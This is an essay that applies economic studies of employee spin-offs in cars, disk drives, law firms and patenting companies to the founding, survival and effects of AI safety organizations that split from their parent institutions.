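*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson 2009, published in a journal in 2010) collects the histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. The founders had often lost an argument with their bosses. Ransom Olds, who made the car industry's first great car, left his company, Olds Motor Works, in 1904 after a fight with its main investor over larger cars and manufacturing defects. Two years later, the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a four-cylinder car as a compromise. The investor's family dropped it at the last minute, and the two men left to build it with another backer. By 1908 Olds Motor Works was no longer a leading firm, and General Motors bought it.

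Much of this evidence comes from the founders themselves, who have reason to remember their former employers as wrong. It also covers only prominent spin-offs, so it leaves out engineers who quit to pursue a bad idea and failed.

Klepper and Thompson built a model of these disagreements. A firm has to choose a strategy *x* without anyone knowing the best strategy, *θ*. The firm is worth *A* − (*x* − *θ*)², where *A* is its value with the best strategy, so a large mistake lowers its value much more than a small one. Each manager estimates *θ* from uncertain evidence, and the firm follows an average of their estimates, weighted by each manager's influence.

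Let Δ be the gap between one manager's estimate and the firm's strategy. She believes the firm is losing Δ² by not doing things her way. If starting her own firm would cost *k*, she leaves when

Δ² ≥ *k*.

Suppose a research group must decide how much effort to put into testing AI models, on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone starts at 0, and then a pilot project suggests 10. The manager who ran the pilot trusts the result more than her colleagues do, so she moves to 8 and they move to 2. She has a third of the influence, so the group settles on 4. That is 4 below her preferred level, and she thinks the group is losing 16 points of value as a result. If she would lose 20 points by leaving, she stays. Then a new director cuts her influence to a sixth. The group moves to 3, which is 5 below her preferred level, and the loss she sees rises to 25 points, so she leaves.

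She would also leave if leaving became easier. If it set her back 15 points, she would have gone while she still had a third of the influence. A funder that can award a very large grant within weeks, as Coefficient Giving did for Resolution, makes leaving easier for anyone who might get one. More people will then leave over smaller disagreements, which is good if they tend to be right.

Klepper and Thompson have to explain why the colleagues don't simply talk until they agree. In theory the colleagues would, if they shared their evidence honestly and knew how reliable it was. Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better evidence than the others and that her colleagues can't tell. The person who leaves is therefore usually the one with the better idea, and they admit that the success of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model". An overconfident manager with a bad idea would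 also meet the model's condition for leaving.

Still, the model fits some facts that it doesn't assume. Spin-offs become more common when another company buys the parent or when a new chief executive arrives from outside, and both events tend to reduce the influence of existing managers. Among makers of cars, lasers and semiconductors, and among law firms, the rate of spin-offs rises until the parent is about 14 years old and then tends to fall. The model's explanation is that managers at a new firm have little evidence to argue about, and that they settle most of their arguments as the firm ages. But they can only do so if the best strategy stays the same. In AI safety it may change with every generation of AI systems, so the arguments might never be settled.

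*Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) extended the model to employees who leave to keep using an approach that their employer is abandoning. When Xerox gave up on one type of laser, for example, several technical employees left and continued to make it. Rishub Jain similarly left Google DeepMind to continue his oversight research.

Agarwal and colleagues found that disk drive makers strong in either technology or bringing new products to market produced more spin-offs, but those strong in both produced fewer than the two separate effects would suggest. Seagate and Miniscribe each developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it, and some of their frustrated employees founded Conner Peripherals. An AI company that pays for safety research and then ignores the results may lose its researchers in the same way.

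### Whether spin-offs last longer

Agarwal and colleagues compared spin-offs with three other kinds of new disk drive maker: start-ups with no ties to the industry, established companies from other industries, and ventures backed by an existing disk drive maker. Spin-offs were the most likely to survive. The backed ventures are the closest match for an AI safety project that becomes a separate organization but keeps its parent's support. Their technology was about as good as the spin-offs', yet they did not clearly outlive the start-ups with no industry ties. But the study included very few backed ventures, and it grouped subsidiaries with joint ventures.

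Law firms are a better comparison than factories for most AI safety organizations because, like them, law firms have little of value besides their people and contacts. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used an annual legal directory to follow Silicon Valley law partnerships over fifty years. He counted a new firm as the offspring of another firm in the area if one of its founders had recently worked there. He estimated that during their first six years, offspring were about 38 percent less likely to fail in any given year than new firms with no such founder. He found no clear difference after that.

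In the largest study, *Born Different*, Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) used American patents to identify spin-offs. They counted a new company as a spin-off if an inventor on one of its first patents had previously patented at a different firm. Spin-offs had a 33 percent lower risk of exit than other new companies. About 36 percent were still active at age 15, compared with 20 percent of the others. Some of these inventors may have been early employees rather than founders, but the method works fairly well. It picked out 21 of 25 patent-holding disk drive spin-offs that other researchers had identified from industry reports.

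| Study | Companies | Spin-offs among them | What counts as the end of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 153 disk drive makers that entered after 1977 | 40 | It leaves the industry, unless another firm buys it |
| Phillips | 513 law partnerships, 1946–1996 | 137 | It leaves the directory or shrinks to one lawyer |
| Baslandze and Vardishvili | 63,561 patenting companies that entered in 1981–1999 | 18,012 | It receives its last patent |

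Klepper and Thompson report the same advantage over other start-ups for makers of cars, tires, lasers and medical devices, and for wine producers. A Danish study of the whole private sector also found it, as long as the parent was not closing down. Because this pattern appears in so many industries, there is little doubt that spin-offs last longer than other start-ups, but it is less clear whether having a parent is the reason.

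Talented people might be more likely to found spin-offs, and they would do well wherever they had worked before. Chatterjee and Rossi-Hansberg's *Spinoffs and the Market for Ideas* offers a theory of how this could happen. In their model, workers know how good their ideas are but employers don't, so an employer pays the same price for a brilliant idea as for an ordinary one. Workers with ordinary ideas sell them to the employer, and only those with very good ideas leave to start a firm.

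An invented example shows how much selection could explain. Suppose companies with able founders have a 50 percent chance of lasting 15 years, and other companies have a 10 percent chance. If 65 percent of spin-offs have able founders, 36 percent of spin-offs will survive. If 25 percent of other start-ups have able founders, 20 percent of those will survive. These are the survival rates Baslandze and Vardishvili found, even though nobody in the example learned anything from a parent company. Their comparisons of patent output between companies of the same age, state and field of technology don't measure founders' ability, so they can't rule out selection.

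Phillips's results are some evidence that inheritance matters too. The founding teams of offspring with a single parent were slightly younger than those of unconnected firms and no larger, so they had no advantage in general experience. The offspring's lead also seemed to fade after six years. Clients and working habits brought from an old firm would produce a temporary lead like this, whereas greater ability should keep helping. But his estimates for older firms are very imprecise, and the patent data show spin-offs still ahead after 15 years.

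Phillips found that name partners, the senior lawyers whose names the firm carries, usually founded the most durable firms. Coming from a large firm helped junior lawyers but, if anything, hurt name partners. If ability were all that mattered, the leaders of large firms should have done best. Phillips thinks they brought habits that suited a large organization but not a small one. A senior manager who leaves a large AI company to start a nonprofit with five employees could easily make the same mistake.

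### Whether better parents have better offspring

In most of the industries that Klepper and Thompson reviewed, more successful companies produced more spin-offs, and those spin-offs were more successful. In the laser industry, successful companies also produced more spin-offs, but those spin-offs were not more successful. One study of disk drives found that companies with better technology had spin-offs with better technology, but another found that those spin-offs survived no longer than others, and perhaps not as long.

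Disk-drive spin-offs inherited only a modest part of their parents' technological advantage. Agarwal and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 1 on how much data its drives could store per square inch. A company scored 1 if its drives were the best in every size it made. They estimated that each extra point for the parent added 0.15 to the spin-off's score, so a spin-off whose parent had scored 0.8 instead of 0.4 would score only 0.06 higher. Spin-offs resembled their parents more in how early they were to market. About a third of spin-offs from pioneering parents were pioneers too, compared with 7 percent of those from other parents.

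Baslandze and Vardishvili looked at whether a parent was a technological leader in its field in the five years before an inventor left. Spin-offs from leading parents later produced more patents that others cited heavily. This held even among parents with similar numbers of patents, so the quality of the parent's work seems to matter more than the amount.

Selection is an even bigger problem here than it is for survival. Good companies attract good people, some of whom later leave and found good companies. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a talented employee improves the parent's decisions and then runs a successful spin-off. Both companies do well because of her, even if she learned nothing at the parent. Baslandze and Vardishvili accept that selection, easier access to money and greater motivation could all contribute to their result. A funder that wants to know what MATS adds to its fellows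 has the same problem.

Phillips also found that offspring were more than twice as likely to fail if the parent had failed shortly before they started. He thinks these offspring inherited the parent's bad habits or had few clients to take with them. But a lawyer who is still at a firm when it collapses may have had fewer offers from elsewhere, so selection could again explain the difference.

Whether a strong parent trained its people well or merely hired good ones may not matter much to a funder choosing between founders, since the parent is a useful sign either way. It matters much more to someone who wants to produce new founders, because if parents mostly hire good people rather than train them, two years at METR won't turn an average researcher into a good founder.

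The law firms whose founders came from several local firms failed more than twice as often as those with one parent firm, perhaps because the founders disagreed about how to run the firm. This group had only 19 firms, so chance could explain the difference. Still, Resolution also has more than one parent, and its founders would be wise to agree early on which parent's practices to keep.

### What the parent loses

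Phillips found that when a lawyer left to start a new firm nearby, the parent firm's risk of failure rose more than fourfold. His estimates imply that the risk was still about two and a half times the normal level after five years and took roughly 14 years to return to normal. He controlled for how many lawyers of each rank left for any reason, so the added risk is beyond the ordinary damage from losing staff.

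The danger to the parent firm was clearest when a name partner left to start a new one, because name partners dealt with the most important clients. There was weaker evidence of danger when other partners left. When a junior lawyer left one of the smallest firms to start another, the parent became less likely to fail, and Phillips suggests that the two firms may have helped each other.

The parent was also more likely to fail if the new firm competed with it closely. Its risk of failure was about 1.5 times the usual level when the new firm worked in no more than a quarter of its areas of law, and about seven times the usual level when the new firm worked in more than half of them. By this standard, METR's departure should have done the Alignment Research Center little harm, and it doesn't seem to have done much.

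OpenAI grew enormously after the Anthropic split, although Phillips's result would predict serious trouble for a parent that lost very senior people to a direct competitor. The law firms he studied were much smaller, with an average of about 11 lawyers each in 1996, and he warns that his result may hold only for small and medium-sized organizations. He also expects other researchers to have more trouble confirming his findings about parents than those about offspring. But many AI safety nonprofits are about the size of his law firms, so they have more reason to worry about such departures than OpenAI did.

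Baslandze and Vardishvili found a milder effect in the patent data. They studied 4,393 companies that had each lost inventors once, and compared those whose inventors helped start a new company with those whose inventors joined an existing one. In the year after the departure, the parents of new companies produced about 8 percent fewer patents than the comparison would predict, but they recovered by the fifth year. Both groups had lost inventors, so the 8 percent is the additional loss when the departure creates a new company. Selection could explain some of this loss, since inventors who start companies may be better than those who take another job.

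The parent's decline may also come before the spin-offs. Fairchild Semiconductor produced 24 spin-offs, including Intel, but it was already declining when most of them left. In Klepper and Thompson's model, this order is normal because the disagreement that drives someone out also means the firm has been following a poor strategy.

Phillips tested whether the lawyers who left to start new firms were leaving firms that were likely to fail. He estimated each firm's risk of failure from its size, age, growth and other public facts, and found that riskier firms were not clearly more likely to lose lawyers this way. The result is helpful but not decisive, because a partner may know things that the directory doesn't list, such as that the biggest client is about to leave.

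Spin-offs can be good for an economy even when they hurt their parent companies. Baslandze and Vardishvili used their results to build a model of the American economy, in which spin-offs account for 37 percent of productivity growth. In that model, abolishing non-compete agreements raises growth by 0.10 percentage points, because the gains from new companies outweigh the losses to old ones. That is an argument against waiting periods like the one proposed after Mechanize's founders left Epoch. But it assumes that faster growth is good, which Mechanize's critics disputed.

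### Why AI safety may be different

All these studies measure success by whether companies survive, grow or invent things, but an AI safety nonprofit could raise money for 15 years without making AI safer. Anthropic's commercial success doesn't settle the argument over whether its founders should have started it. Closing can also be the right decision. If Timaeus shut down because its leaders could do more at Resolution, a survival study might record a failure. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in business, where some weak companies carry on for years and others close without having failed.

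AI safety organizations are also funded differently from law firms. A law firm has many clients, and each decides separately whether its work is worth paying for. Many AI safety organizations depend on a few funders, often mainly on Coefficient Giving. A funder that trusts a parent may support that parent's offspring for years, and they will survive whether or not they inherited anything useful. Researchers could then find that better parents have longer-lived offspring when the funder's loyalty explains the difference.

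Having few funders also limits who can leave to start an organization. In Klepper and Thompson's account, someone outside the firm has to see the value of an idea that the bosses rejected. Founders of car companies got money from relatives, suppliers and other people in the industry, and semiconductor founders later turned to venture capital. A safety researcher whose plan Coefficient Giving dislikes has fewer other sources of funding, unless the plan can make money.

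The nearest evidence on founders who leave universities is a study of 40 years of the German laser industry, summarized by SSTI, an American nonprofit that promotes regional innovation. Spin-offs from companies did better than start-ups founded by academics. Experience in an industry probably teaches people what customers want. That knowledge would help Apollo sell Watcher, but it has little to do with whether GovAI gives governments good advice.

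AI safety organizations are also too young and too few for this kind of study. METR has been independent for three years, and the gap in the patent data took 15 years to reach its full size. If 20 spin-outs and 20 other new organizations survived at the same rates as the patenting companies, about seven spin-outs and four of the others would be left after 15 years, and a difference of three could easily be luck. A researcher would need roughly 120 organizations of each kind, or 240 in total, to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Ryan Kidd counts about 150 useful organizations in the whole field.
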